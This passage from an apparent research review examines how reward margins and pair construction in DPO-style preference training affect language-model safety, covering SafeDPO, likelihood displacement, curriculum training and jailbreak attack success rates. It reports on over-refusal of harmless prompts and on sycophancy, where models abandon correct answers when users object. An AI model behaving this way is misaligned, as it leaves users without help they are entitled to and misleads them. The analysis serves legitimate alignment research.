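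IPO's loss also pulls wide margins back, and in Fan and colleagues' comparison it scored 40.6% on AlpacaEval with this model, against 51.9% for DPO. Pulling margins back therefore need not be disastrous, but it doesn't seem to improve the answers. This contrasts with the results for Puli and colleagues' classifiers, though the measures differ. Those classifiers were tested on groups where a known shortcut failed, while AlpacaEval's judge can reward a shortcut the model has learned, such as style.

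### What else changed with the margin

Few of these experiments changed only the margin.

| Study | Change to the margin | What else differed from the baseline | Judge of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ru and colleagues | Larger for all pairs | Filtering and batch composition, except in ablations | GPT-4o |
| Sun and colleagues | Larger targets for confident pairs | One added setting to tune | GPT-4 |
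| Chittepu and colleagues | Larger targets for stronger preferences | How often each pair appears | Reward models and AlpacaEval |
| Khorasani and colleagues | Strength-based targets with a prompt scale | Length normalization and five extra models for fitting the scale | Reward model and GPT-4.1 |
| Deng and colleagues | No target for pairs above the batch mean | Targets elsewhere also changed | GPT-4 Turbo |
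| Fan and colleagues | Target for a ratio | Shape of the loss | GPT-4 models |

Chittepu and colleagues partly controlled for the frequency of pairs by weighting the DPO loss by the rated gap, without adding a target. This weighting acts like repeating the pairs with strong preferences. It gave an UltraRM win rate of 53.7%, compared with 61.3% when the rated gap served as a target. The target therefore had an effect beyond emphasizing strong preferences, at least as measured by UltraRM.

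The effect of a larger margin is harder to separate from the effect of moving further from the reference model. Khorasani and colleagues gave every final model 150 updates, but a target of 2 makes each pair's gradient 1.8 times as large as in plain DPO at the start of training, which acts much like a higher learning rate. Plain DPO might therefore match some of the reported gains with more steps or a higher learning rate. Apart from ODPO's plots of reward against KL divergence, the main comparisons don't match models by distance from the reference model.

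The test prompts also limit what these experiments show about alignment. AlpacaEval's instructions come from outside the training sets, so higher win rates there show some generalization. But most are ordinary requests, and a judge that prefers a clearer or more detailed answer isn't testing whether the model refuses to explain how to make a weapon. Ru and colleagues trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data but still evaluated their models by general win rates. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that UltraFeedback, their source of training prompts, doesn't adequately cover safety.

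### An offset for unsafe responses

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, use a target margin specifically to make models safer. Every pair in their data has a preference for the more helpful response and a label for each response, safe or unsafe. SafeDPO prepares and trains on the pairs as follows:

1. If one response is safe and the other unsafe, the safe one becomes the preferred response, whichever was more helpful.
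2. If both are unsafe, SafeDPO discards the pair.
3. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, the loss subtracts an offset Δ from the reward margin. Pairs with two safe responses keep the ordinary DPO loss.

The aim is to give unsafe responses zero probability, an outcome that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had identified as a flaw in DPO. This is the intended result for a working poison recipe, though it is overfitting for a response that is merely less polished.

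Kim and colleagues prove that the offset Δ doesn't change the optimum. Because the safe response is always preferred in a mixed pair, the loss is lowest at an infinite margin, and subtracting a finite offset doesn't change that. Δ can therefore affect the result only because training stops before the optimum. At a reward margin of 5, the pair's gradient weight is 0.5 with an offset of 5 and 0.007 without one.

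Kim and colleagues trained on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, starting from a fine-tuned Alpaca-7B model, and tested on about 3,000 more from the same dataset. One baseline, DPO-SafeBetter, tests the effect of filtering alone by removing every pair whose preferred response is unsafe and then applying plain DPO. They report that SafeDPO made the model substantially safer while keeping its helpfulness competitive, and that Δ offers a flexible way to increase safety further. They also trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to check that the method scales.

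The comparison with plain DPO doesn't isolate the offset, because SafeDPO also reorders and discards pairs. Varying Δ with those pairs held fixed is a much cleaner test, but it still doesn't control for distance from the reference model. Because the harmful test prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts, a lower rate of harmful answers could also reflect a better fit to that collection.

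A larger offset could also make the model refuse too much. The loss lowers the probability of unsafe answers without specifying what should replace them, so the model could satisfy it by habitually refusing. Kim and colleagues therefore also tested over-refusal with XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. This test can show whether the model has learned to refuse prompts that contain alarming words, but not whether a larger offset protects against disguised harmful requests.

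## Experiments that change the gap between training responses

SafeDPO changed both the loss and the pairs. Other experiments keep the loss fixed, usually at plain DPO, and change only the pairs. A pair is easy when one answer is obviously better and hard when the two are nearly equal. Easy pairs are simpler to fit, so they should produce larger reward margins. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compared samples of 5,000 pairs each and found that easy pairs gave faster convergence, larger reward margins and better-aligned models than hard ones. If the generalization hypothesis is right, easy pairs should also make a model safer on unfamiliar prompts.

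However, experiments seldom change the gap alone. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) raised the rated gap a pair needed for inclusion from one point to five. This cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815 and raised the share of preferred responses that came from a stronger teacher model. Any of these three changes could affect the trained model.

### Seven ways to build a pair

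*More is Less* applied this design to safety. It fine-tuned six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each on 100,000 examples, half of them from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers then used seven methods to build response pairs for 10,000 of that dataset's prompts, and trained every model on each resulting set with DPO for three passes at β = 0.1.

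The test used 100 prompts from AdvBench, a list of plainly worded harmful requests, such as one for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The result is a harmful response rate. The paper calls it an attack success rate, but doesn't describe disguising the requests or adding text to them.

| Preferred and dispreferred response | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of six models | Range |
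|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from the dataset over the model's own | 64% | 57% | 31–69% |
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 56% | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger model's answer over the model's own | 50% | 55% | 33–69% |
| Best over worst from six similar-sized models | 26% | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 27% | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best over worst from 11 models, including GPT-4o | 30% | 22% | 4–39% |
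| Best over worst of the model's own answers | 16% | 14% | 1–29% |

In the "best over worst" rows, a reward model picked both answers. Pairs made entirely from each model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models, and the first three methods always gave the three highest. With 100 prompts, the standard error is at most 5 points. The 40-point difference on Llama 3.1 between using GPT-4o's answers and using the model's own is therefore far larger than sampling error, but many differences between the middle methods are not. Prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data produced a similar pattern.

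A cruder measure, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as harmful, changes the order. On that measure, training on answers from the pool of 11 models did better than training on the model's own answers for five models and tied for the sixth. The GPT-4o scores are more credible. When Mistral 7B v0.3 was trained on its own answers, the keyword measure rated 68% of its answers harmful and GPT-4o rated 3% harmful. Its average GPT-4o score was 1.3 out of 5, so most of its answers without a refusal phrase were harmless.

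The paper gives no over-refusal rate, so the safest models may also refuse harmless requests. Its results table also omits the models before preference training, so it is unclear whether the worst pairs made the models less safe or only failed to make them safer.

The researchers also built pairs for 10,000 general prompts and tested the models on five benchmarks of knowledge, truthfulness and common sense. The method made little difference to their scores. Llama 3.1's average stayed between 56% and 58%, so general benchmarks would not have revealed the safety problem.

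### Did the models learn who wrote the answer?

When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and the model wrote the rejected ones, the training loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps. It fell slowly when the model wrote both. *More is Less* doesn't report reward margins, but the DPO loss depends only on them, so it is safe to infer that the margins on the training pairs were wide. If the average loss were 0.01, for example, the average margin would be at least 4.6, and at most 1.4% of pairs could have a margin of zero or less. The margins on the test prompts are unknown.

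The paper attributes this to the models learning a shortcut. The researchers tested how easily a linear classifier could separate preferred from dispreferred responses. Its scores for the GPT-4o pairs clustered near 1 and 0 with almost no overlap, while its scores for the model's own answers overlapped considerably. Across models and datasets, harmful responses were rarest when the classifier did moderately well. The paper suggests that very separable pairs let the model rely on superficial differences, and that barely separable ones carry a weak or contradictory safety signal.

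High separability alone doesn't prove there is a shortcut. A refusal and a working poison recipe are easy to tell apart because one is harmful, which is the difference the model should learn. The plot also shows only a correlation, because separability varied along with who wrote the answers and how the researchers labeled them.

Attempts to find the shortcut failed. The researchers took the pairs with human-preferred answers over the model's own, which had given a harmful response rate of 51%, apparently on Llama 2 7B. They tried three changes:

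- Matching the average length of preferred and dispreferred responses gave 49%.
- Removing formatting artifacts, such as stray speaker labels, gave 60%.
- Keeping only pairs whose two answers were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%.

With 100 test prompts, even the 9-point increase could be due to chance. None of these features seems to be the main cause, at least for this kind of pair. The paper concludes that more complex, hidden features are responsible but doesn't identify any.

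The results don't fit an alternative explanation, which is that DPO teaches less from off-policy responses (those the trained model didn't write itself) because they are unlike anything the model would produce. If that were the cause, pairs with two off-policy responses should do worst. But the original human-labeled pairs, which came entirely from other models, gave Llama 3.1 a harmful response rate of 27%, and replacing only the dispreferred responses with the model's own raised the rate to 64%. The same replacement increased harmful responses in all six models, although it made the pairs more on-policy.

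This is good evidence that mixing sources did more damage than off-policy text did. It isn't conclusive, because the earlier fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF had made the models familiar with answers like those in the dataset. Off-policy text could also explain part of the smaller difference, between 27% and the 16% from the model's own answers.

Studies of general helpfulness don't support avoiding off-policy pairs in every case either. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that off-policy pairs beat on-policy pairs on a Mistral base model but did worse on instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that on-policy pairs help mainly on tasks with objectively right answers, such as math.

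Wrong labels are another possible cause, and the paper doesn't test for them. The three worst methods used the model's own answer as the rejected one without checking that it was worse. The models had already received some safety training, so some of their answers were probably refusals, which DPO would have made less likely. In the other four methods, a person or a reward model compared the answers. The paper describes a variant in which a reward model also checks the GPT-4o pairs, which would help separate the two explanations, but the results table doesn't include it.

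*Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on response pairs from two sources, with every label checked. The preferred response was a successful refusal by Gemini, and the dispreferred one was a harmful answer that a jailbreak had drawn from the Llama model. In one run, the training data left out all prompts about Native Americans. The share of those prompts that the model resisted, called the defense rate, rose from 32% to 73%. In another run, the data left out a jailbreak that uses logical rationalization, and the defense rate against it rose from 6% to 39%.

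These results show that pairs from two sources can improve safety on unfamiliar prompts. The defense rate doesn't account for over-refusal, but the results suggest that mixed sources alone don't explain the failures in *More is Less*.

### Consistent differences spread

A theorem explains why DPO can learn any difference between two sources. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, assume that preferred and dispreferred responses are independent draws from distributions p₊ and p₋. The optimum of the DPO loss is then

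π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (p₊(y) / p₋(y))^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, a response that is twice as common in the preferred source as in the other has its probability multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, before rescaling. The formula doesn't include quality, so the multiplier is the same whether the preferred source is safer or merely uses more bullet points.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much one style feature reveals when the same two models write every pair. If the feature appears in a share p₊ of preferred responses and p₋ of dispreferred ones, guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability

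½ + ½ · |p₊ − p₋|

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, guessing the preferred answer from bullet points alone is right 75% of the time, no matter how many pairs are collected. A feature that is balanced overall can still have this problem. Suppose the preferred model uses a feature 40 percentage points more often in math and 40 points less often in coding. Across equal numbers of math and coding pairs, the feature doesn't predict the label, but within each subject it identifies the label 70% of the time.

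Curci and colleagues then trained models on such pairs and measured the reward margins. Pairs from two fixed models gave substantially larger margins and higher preference accuracy than pairs from many models, but worse benchmark results. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the original data from many models raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while data from fixed pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. Adding more source models, even without a judge to label the answers, partly closed this gap in benchmark results. The experiment supports the shortcut account, but the benchmarks test general skills such as math and following instructions, not safety.

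*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies an alignment failure in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate of this failure in the open model OLMo 3 7B rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Nearly half of the preference pairs used answers from Qwen3-32B as preferred and answers from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as dispreferred. Qwen3-32B gives in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

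Training on only those pairs gave a rate of 35%, while swapping the labels gave 0.6%. Both answers were off-policy in both runs, so off-policy text can't explain the difference. The training data also contained almost nothing resembling the test. Only 11 examples in the whole dataset had a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model abandoning a correct answer.

Across 15 such models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Blank and colleagues tried six other preference losses and found at least as much sycophancy with each of them. One was IPO, which reduces wide margins, so limiting the margin didn't stop the model from learning the difference between the sources.

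Such spreading can also be useful. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that pairs from the same two Qwen models improved math and coding in the reasoning version of the model, although fine-tuning directly on the preferred answers made it worse. Preferences can therefore generalize far from the training prompts. A wide gap between the sources creates many differences that could generalize, and the experimenter can't choose which ones do.

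In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show that a model can extrapolate far beyond a small but consistent difference between responses. They trained a Llama model on pairs in which the preferred answer had three bold section headings and the other had two. The model averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training and 81.1 afterwards, when it turned almost every word into a heading. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 1.1, while training on pairs with three headings in both answers left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

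### How large a gap helps

Geng and colleagues also varied the quality gap directly. They took seven Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs, always preferring the larger model's answer. GPT-4o rated samples of the answers from 1 to 5. They then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset. Performance on 11 general benchmarks rose with the average rating gap up to about 0.55, then leveled off.

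The two exceptions with narrow gaps paired answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model in the same family, and both made the trained model worse. Training lowered the probability of both answers in those pairs. Geng and colleagues suspect that lowering both probabilities is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the trained model's own.

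Pan and colleagues found that the gap matters less than the quality of the preferred responses. Performance barely changed when they varied only the rejected responses, but it rose when they improved both responses and kept the gap the same. Geng and colleagues, by contrast, found little benefit from preferred responses that were better than the model's own. The studies used different models and data, and in most datasets a wider gap also comes with a better preferred response, so neither study settles the question for general skills.

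Even when all the answers come from a single source, the widest gap isn't always best. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled many answers from one model and paired the best with others of varying quality. The most useful dispreferred answer scored about two standard deviations below the mean, not at the bottom. This result, too, concerns general helpfulness.

### Selecting pairs by their margins

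Another approach filters existing pairs. Huang and colleagues noticed that researchers had been using two conflicting rules, one favoring a large rated gap and the other a small current margin in the language model. Their alignment-potential metric combines them:

alignment potential = |rated gap| − |current margin|

A high score means that the reward model clearly separates the two responses but the language model does not yet. Every DPO reward margin is zero before training, so Huang and colleagues measure the language model's current margin with SimPO's score instead.

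The absolute values protect against wrong labels. In one pair from the first section, the reward model gave the incorrect answer a higher score. Without the absolute values, that pair would score 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and would rank near the top. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

However, the metric doesn't show which model is wrong. Suppose the reward model favors a refusal over a working poison recipe by 6.2, while the language model favors the recipe by 5.5. This pair also scores 0.7, so the filter would probably discard it, although safety training needs pairs like it.

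Huang and colleagues trained models with SimPO on the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were higher than after training on a random 40%, by 2.5 points for a Llama 3 model and 6.2 points for a Gemma 2 model. On Arena-Hard the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. The advantage was less consistent when they generated new prompts and selected 10,000 of the resulting pairs. With SimPO, the selected pairs gave Llama 8.0 more points on AlpacaEval 2 than 10,000 extra pairs built from ordinary UltraFeedback prompts, but with DPO they gave only 0.2 more.

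Huang and colleagues generated both answers in each pair with the model they were training, so pairs with a large gap in ratings didn't introduce another writer's style. Neither benchmark tests safety.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, prefer pairs with large margins according to every available estimate. One estimate is the rated gap from a reward model. Another is the reward margin of a small language model after DPO on 2,000 random pairs. They convert each estimate into a rough probability that the label is right, p₁ or p₂, and combine the two:

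P = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Estimates of 0.9 and 0.6 combine to give 0.93, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5, so disagreement moves a pair down the ranking. The small model's margin is a second estimate of whether the label is correct. Huang and colleagues' current margin measures what the model still has to learn, so their method can favor small margins and the other method large ones without contradiction.

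The table shows win rates, judged by GPT-4, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 2,000 selected pairs from each of three datasets.

| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs in the dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest rated gap | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Largest small-model margin | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
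| Small-model margin near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative small-model margin | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Highest combined probability | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |

The combined method did well on all three datasets, while each single estimate failed on at least one. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite approach, which is to select pairs with a small implicit margin because they get larger gradient weights. In all three columns here, though, pairs with a margin near zero did worse than random pairs.

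Only the dialogue column includes harmlessness, and it combines helpful and harmless conversations in one win rate. The selected pairs didn't beat the full dataset on dialogue, so the large gains were limited to summaries and general instructions.

In an experiment with a larger Llama model, the pairs chosen by *Less is More* made the loss fall and the margin grow fastest among the methods compared, and they also led to better answers. In *More is Less*, a fast fall in loss came with much worse safety. The pairs with the most negative margins help explain the difference. Many were probably mislabeled, yet the model fitted them about as quickly as the good ones and then performed badly. A rapidly growing margin shows that the pairs are easy to fit, whether the model is learning good behavior, a shortcut or a labeling error.

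### Best-of-N pairs and the missing middle

Many developers make pairs by sampling N answers to a prompt, preferring the best and pairing it with the worst or with a random one of the others. A larger N makes the difference more obvious. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied what a reward model learns from such pairs. In a simplified version that draws the dispreferred answer independently, the ideal reward model separates answers y and y′ by

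N · log(F(y) / F(y′)) + a bounded term

F(y) is the share of sampled answers that score no higher than y. For answers at the 60th and 20th percentiles, the main term is 4.4 when N is 4 and 17.6 when N is 16. The answers are the same in both cases, so the larger margin comes entirely from the sampling procedure.

Larger margins make the correct order easier to learn from few pairs, but as N grows, the best answers appear in nearly every pair and comparisons between middling answers become rare. On UltraFeedback, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave about the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though the N = 2 set needed only half as many generated answers. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are cheap.

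For safety pairs, they advise keeping mediocre answers (flawed but not obviously dangerous) in the pool, because these can raise the main term in the formula. If a harmful answer is at the 10th percentile and an acceptable one is at the 30th, that term is N · log 3. Adding mediocre answers between them might move the acceptable one to the 50th percentile, which raises the term to N · log 5. If the pool contains mostly excellent answers, the reward model gets little training on the boundary between harmful and acceptable answers.

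The experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF with N = 4 and ten random seeds. Sampling more low-scoring answers improved the reward model's accuracy, and sampling more high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. This fits the advice, but a pool with more low-scoring answers probably also contains more harmful ones, so exposure to harmful text could itself have helped. The experiment measured how well a reward model ranks existing answers. It did not include training a language model on the pairs to see whether it gave fewer harmful answers.

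## Safety training scored on refusals, unfamiliar prompts and attacks

A reward margin compares two given answers, so it can grow even as the model becomes less likely to write the preferred one. Suppose the preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal with a log-probability of −50, and the dispreferred answer is a harmful reply at −52. After training with β = 0.1, their log-probabilities are −60 and −92. The refusal has fallen by 10 and the harmful reply by 40, so the reward margin is 0.1 × 30 = 3, and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.049. The model ranks the pair correctly before and after training, but it is now about 22,000 times less likely to write that refusal.

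This is likelihood displacement. Its effect on safety depends on which answers gain the lost probability, but the reward margin is the same whichever answers gain it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the displacement benign when those answers are as good as the preferred one, such as the same refusal in other words, and catastrophic when they are much worse, such as a third reply that complies with the request.

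### Which answers gain

Razin and colleagues first studied displacement by training each model with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. Pairs with opposite meanings did less damage. When Llama learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

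The explanation lies in the model's last layer, which holds a row of weights W for every word. During training on one such pair, the log-probability of any other word z changes at a rate proportional to

W_z · (W₊ − W₋)

plus a term that is the same for all words. Suppose each row has only two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−1.5, 1). Their difference is (0.5, −1). For "Yes" at (1, 0) the product is 0.5, and for "Nope" at (−1, 0) it is −0.5, so "Yes" gains on "Nope". The two negatives largely cancel, and what remains of the agreement direction points toward "Yes".

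For longer answers, the embeddings matter too. Write H₊ for the sum of the embeddings that the model produces over the course of the preferred answer, and H₋ for the same sum over the dispreferred one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − |H₊|²

Higher scores predict more displacement. The score is 0 if the two sums are equal and −|H₊|² if they are at right angles. To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs taken from different points in the ranking. The higher the scores in a set, the more probability the preferred answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring sets they gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other barely predicted these changes. The results were similar with IPO, so pulling wide margins back doesn't prevent displacement.

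### Training on two refusals

Razin and colleagues ran the safety experiment on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. They sampled two answers from the model for each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. They marked refusals as better than non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. DPO then reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Refusal was the only training goal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

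For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, like "No" and "Never", and training on these pairs moved probability toward compliance. In *More is Less*, pairs made from the model's own answers gave the lowest harmful response rates, so using the same model to write both answers evidently helps only if the answers differ in safety.

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies:

- Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates above their starting level. They used a version of the score adjusted for length, because a long dispreferred answer tends to have a high score. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again.
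- Adding a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer, prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did.
- Pairs from a variety of other models, with human labels, caused no displacement.

The high-scoring pairs tended to contain two refusals or two non-refusals, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. A developer could therefore avoid many high-scoring pairs, without computing the score, by always pairing a refusal with a harmful answer. The two responses in such a pair are also easy to tell apart, so the data that prevent displacement probably also produce wide margins.

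The margin can also grow without changing what the model writes. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, tried DPO three times on small Portuguese-language models that complied with harmful requests, and it failed each time. In one attempt, the training margin reached what they call a perfect value, but the model's answers did not change. Supervised training on safe answers worked.

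### Displacement that ends in refusal

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao et al., 2025) tracked displacement over time in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers. The preferred answers became more likely at first. Once the probability of the dispreferred answers was close to zero, the preferred answers became less likely too, and the probability moved to two answers that no training pair contained. The effect was milder when both answers in a pair started out likely, as a model's own answers usually do.

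Yan and colleagues trace this to an imbalance in the gradient. The gradient with respect to the dispreferred answer's probability is π(y₊)/π(y₋) times as large as the gradient with respect to the preferred answer's. If the preferred answer has probability 0.4 and the dispreferred one 0.004, it is 100 times as large. This imbalance depends on the choice of scale, because DPO's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size. The more important part of their explanation is that the two answers often share words and patterns, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other.

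Later methods try to widen the margin without this side effect. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for replacements for the KL penalty that are designed to resist displacement. *ACPO* (2026), which trains models that handle images and text, puts most of the training pressure on the dispreferred answer. The preferred answer's reward stayed fairly steady, and the margin was at least as large as under DPO. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that an SFT term largely suppressed the decline of preferred answers, but it includes no run without the term for comparison.

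Displacement doesn't always lead to harmful answers. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) gave eight families of base models basic instruction training and then safety training on PKU-SafeRLHF. DPO and SafeDPO sharply lowered the likelihood of preferred answers, yet the resulting models had some of the lowest attack success rates. They also refused more harmless requests and gave lower-quality answers, so much of the displaced probability may have gone to unnecessary refusals. IPO, which limits the margin, caused little over-refusal but made the models only slightly safer.

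Cherednichenko and Klypa's own loss does the reverse of a target margin. Write d for the raw log-probability gap between the two answers. The loss is

−log σ(d + τ), with τ = 1

plus a penalty for changing the likelihood of either answer. Because they add τ where a target margin would subtract it, and don't multiply d by a small β, the loss pushes hard until the model ranks the pair correctly and then almost stops. At a gap of 5, the gradient weight is 0.002. Under DPO with β = 0.1, a relative change of 5 still leaves a weight of 0.38. The new loss made models nearly as resistant to attacks as DPO did, without the over-refusal. Very wide margins were therefore not necessary for safety in these tests, although the penalty may account for some of the benefit.

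### A curriculum with wider margins and fewer harmful answers

The best evidence for large margins comes from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026). Its method, Staged-Competence, keeps the DPO loss but changes the reference model and the order of the preference pairs.

Kumar and colleagues began by cleaning the data. The preferred answer in PKU-SafeRLHF is the safer of two, which may still be harmful, while in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data it is often the more helpful one. A GPT-4o-mini judge rated 82% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87% of the dispreferred answers in Anthropic's data as safe. Kumar and colleagues kept only the 10,931 pairs, out of 92,840, that had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe dispreferred one.

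They trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B that no longer had built-in refusals, so any safe behavior had to come from the new training. Staged-Competence has four steps:

1. The model answers every prompt before training. A pair counts as easy if this answer resembles the safe answer more than the unsafe one.
2. The pairs, sorted from easy to hard, form three equal stages.
3. Each stage starts with its easiest pairs and draws on a growing pool. After a quarter of the stage, the pool contains the easiest half of the stage's pairs.
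4. At the end of a stage, the trained model becomes the reference model for the next one.

The reported margins on held-out pairs were about 2.5 times as large as with standard DPO, while preference accuracy rose by only 1 to 3 percentage points. The harmful response rate on unfamiliar prompts, averaged over three benchmarks and the three models, fell from 23.5% to 9.9%. The average success rate of five kinds of attack fell from 37.4% to 20.9%.

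Over-refusal can't account for the improvement. On XSTest, the over-refusal rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3% for Llama, stayed at zero for Qwen and fell from 1.6% to 1.1% for Yi. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1 to 3 points. The GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with human raters on 93% of 200 answers, and nearly all of its errors were harmful answers it rated safe.

Kumar and colleagues also checked that the test prompts were unfamiliar. Harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. A simple classifier could also tell test prompts from training prompts almost perfectly, although it may have relied on differences in wording rather than in the kind of harm. The harmful response rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5% in the rarer categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the others. Both rates fell by about three-quarters, which is a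 strong result for categories with so little training data. Kumar and colleagues emphasize that the rarer categories had the larger drop in percentage points, but they also started from a higher rate.

On a larger and noisier set of 45,175 pairs, Staged-Competence reduced Qwen's harmful response rate from 58.5% to 23.2%, but Llama's only from 72.2% to 65.6%. Models that kept their original safety training had little room to improve.

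Wider margins on held-out pairs, fewer harmful answers and low over-refusal together match most of what the generalization hypothesis predicts.

### Did the margin cause the improvement?

Kumar and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately. The table shows their results averaged over the three models. The attack column covers the two attacks they ran on every method.

| Method | Reference model | Order of pairs | Preference accuracy | Harmful responses, unfamiliar prompts | Attack success |
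|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Fixed | Random | 86.2% | 23.5% | 34.6% |
| Sequential | Fixed | Easy to hard | 86.3% | 19.3% | 29.9% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Fixed | Growing pool | 86.2% | 13.9% | 23.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Updated twice | Random within each stage | 88.1% | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| Staged-Competence | Updated twice | Growing pool within each stage | 88.0% | 9.9% | 15.7% |

Updating the reference model raised preference accuracy, but the growing pool reduced harmful responses more. With a fixed reference model, the growing pool reduced them by almost 10 points and left accuracy unchanged. Updating the reference model in stages, with random order, reduced them by about 4.5 points. The main margin comparison covers only standard DPO and the complete method, so it doesn't show whether the growing pool widened margins. If it didn't, most of the safety gain came from something other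 than wider margins.

Updating the reference model also lets the model move further from where it started. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, derived how the margin m of a single pair grows under DPO with a fixed reference model. Starting from zero, it satisfies

e^m + m = 1 + β²t

where t is training time in suitable units. Growth soon becomes very slow, and reaching a margin of 9 takes about 370 times as long as reaching 3. A new reference model resets the margin to zero and the gradient weight to 0.5. Three stages that each reach a margin of 3 would move a pair just as far as a single margin of 9, in only three times the time needed to reach 3. Staged-Competence uses different pairs in each stage, so the effect on any one pair is smaller, but pairs about similar requests also widen each other's margins.

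Kumar and colleagues' margin curves jump at the start of each new stage. They attribute the jumps to the new signal from harder pairs, but the reset would cause them too. The reset also weakens the penalty that keeps the model near its original behavior. The safer model may therefore have benefited from moving further from that behavior, and its wide margin may only reflect that movement.

The factor of 2.5 compares raw log-probability gaps, which depend on where the model started. Kumar and colleagues left out the reference model because it changes between stages. Suppose the gap began at −20 and ended at 20 under standard DPO and at 50 under Staged-Competence. The final gaps differ by a factor of 2.5, but the changes from the start, 40 and 70, differ by a factor of 1.75. If the gap had begun at 10, the changes would be 10 and 40, a factor of 4. Measuring every method against the original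 model would have avoided this problem.

Another of their experiments counts against the causal reading. They trained models on half of the pairs in each stage and report that the margins still grew larger than those from standard DPO with all the data. The half-data Llama model was safer than its standard DPO counterpart, with an average harmful response rate of 12% against 24%, while the half-data Qwen model was less safe, at 46% against 33%. These were single training runs, but they suggest that a larger margin doesn't guarantee fewer harmful answers, even with the same training method.

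Yi received four passes through the data per stage instead of five because a fifth slightly degraded the quality of its answers, a sign of over-optimization. The best settings were therefore close to the point where more training made the answers worse.

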